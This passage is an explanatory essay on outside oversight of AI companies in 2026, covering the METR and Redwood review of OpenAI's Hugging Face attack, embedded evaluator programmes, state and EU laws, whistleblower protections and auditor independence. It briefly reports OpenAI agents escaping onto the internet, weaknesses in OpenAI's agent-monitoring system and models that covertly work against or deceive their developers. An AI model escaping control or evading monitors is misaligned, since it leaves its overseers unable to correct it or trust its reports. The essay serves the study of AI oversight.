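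Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, three organizations that now assess AI companies. They have relevant experience, but their organizations could also benefit if audits became standard.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's review of the Hugging Face attack was much smaller than such an audit. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, from the non-profit Redwood Research, first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

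According to its title in METR's *Featured Research*, the review covers the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". Evidence of normalization would have to come from the behaviour of the staff, above all from why the on-call responders let the test continue on 27 June. Most of what outsiders know about that decision comes from OpenAI's own report.

METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents up to 21 July, and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outside testers can find a fault in a short visit, but they have to come back to check whether the company has fixed it and whether it has returned.

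### Are the embedded evaluators in place?

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this access. Outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and norms, which nobody can test by questioning a model.

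Both programmes had begun by the end of November. Anthropic's programme came closer to the promise, at least for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of that access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its programme with four organizations on 16 November.

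| Evaluator | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological part of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Tests models and their behaviour | Paid by Anthropic and already its business partner |
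| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, checking whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
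| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticize publicly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought stricter terms. Reuters had reported days earlier that they wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

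OpenAI's evaluators are less free to investigate on their own. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

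The choice of interviewees matters because few people may know about a problem. Suppose (with invented numbers) that five of 100 relevant employees have seen agents escape, and an evaluator interviews 15 people chosen at random. The chance of interviewing at least one of the five is about 56%. If the company chooses the 15 instead, it could leave out all five, even without knowing what they had seen.

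Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that if OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. He welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose such credible partners, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Apollo's right to explain these limits at least prevents readers from mistaking a narrow review for a complete one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that right as an essential part of the agreement.

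OpenAI's programme, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, could catch tests that no longer detect bad behaviour. It is less likely to catch a manager shortening a schedule or dismissing a warning, because most of the work concerns models rather than decisions. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to notice both, if it stays long enough to compare one release with the next.

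A company can still limit what outsiders learn. Midway through METR's earlier study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, Bot Mutiny reports. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion about it. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but checking that split every year would give one of the better measures of production pressure.

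### What the laws can catch

Outsiders can do some checks without a company's invitation. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that criticized Google's handling of Deep Think, runs a tracker that records changes to AI companies' published policies. Anyone can use such a tracker to compare today's threshold with the first version and spot unannounced edits. But a tracker can't detect when a company interprets the same words more loosely, and it doesn't cover testing time or internal warnings.

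California's SB 53 makes some outside checks easier. Since January 2026, large developers have had to review their safety frameworks every year, and to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. Outsiders can therefore see when a developer changes its thresholds, and the law's rule on transparency reports lets them see when documents are late. The law doesn't set a minimum testing time or require good reasons for a change.

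The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most near misses would fall outside the definition, probably including the sighting of OpenAI's agents on the internet in May. The law doesn't require an independent audit, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors.

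New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. This should bring serious incidents to light sooner, but only if someone inside the company recognizes them as incidents.

The European Union's rules go further on outside testing. Companies that follow the Code of Practice must bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. They must also report serious incidents and give the EU's AI Office their reasons for changing a framework. Officials can learn of weak tests or a loosened threshold from these reports, even if the public never sees them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

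The most prominent enforcement case by the end of November 2026, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, relied on older kinds of law. The attorney general accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from practices he considers risky. He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

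If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents, which might show why responders allowed the June test to continue. An embedded evaluator who depends on OpenAI's approval has no such power. However, a company that fears being sued over a strict promise may publish a vaguer one.

### Protection for staff who speak up

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated. Normalization makes this problem worse because the people involved may not be breaking any rules.

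California's SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns. An employee who assesses or manages the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken the law. The company can't retaliate if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the danger existed. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who reported. But these protections cover only staff whose job includes assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer on a product team who notices a skipped test may have to rely on more general laws.

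The European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Here again, people who report practices that are dangerous but allowed are not protected. New York's existing labour law is broader in this respect because it also protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

These protections are most useful when warnings are ignored. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had already spoken up, but they lacked someone with the power to act who wasn't worried about the release date. The protections don't help when nobody is concerned about a practice. New employees are more likely to find a practice strange, so a company could ask them after their first month which rules their colleagues don't seem to follow.

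### Do auditors adapt to their clients?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, economists including Esther Duflo assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

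AI companies still choose their evaluators. Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

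METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it needs access to companies, and it disclosed that criticizing redactions could affect that access in the future. It also disclosed that a member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a role with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

A reviewer can still criticize a company in public even if it depends on that company for access, at least while other companies also want the reviewer's approval. In its assessment of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented, but other evidence persuaded it that the risk was very low.

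Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a separate body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. The Gujarat experiment suggests that how auditors are paid deserves at least as much attention. A shared fund could pay evaluators, and someone other than the company could assign them.

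### Auditing a standard that has moved

Independence doesn't help if the auditor checks the wrong standard. In the earlier invented example, an honest auditor reviewing the eighth release, which had 27 days of testing, would find that it fully complied with the 20% rule.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims and to judge companies against regulations, industry best practices and the companies' own policies. Using several standards makes it harder for one company to lower the requirements on its own. But California's law relies on the company's own framework, and industry best practice can decline if every company cuts the same tests. Auditors should therefore also receive the first version of each important standard and report the total change since then.

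Auditors can also get used to a company's habits, especially if they work in its offices for years. Replacing them regularly would help, but new people take time to understand the evidence. METR reported that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, even for the company's own researchers. A company could keep some of the auditors for continuity and replace the rest each year. Before seeing what their predecessors accepted, the new auditors should read the original standard and write down what they would require.
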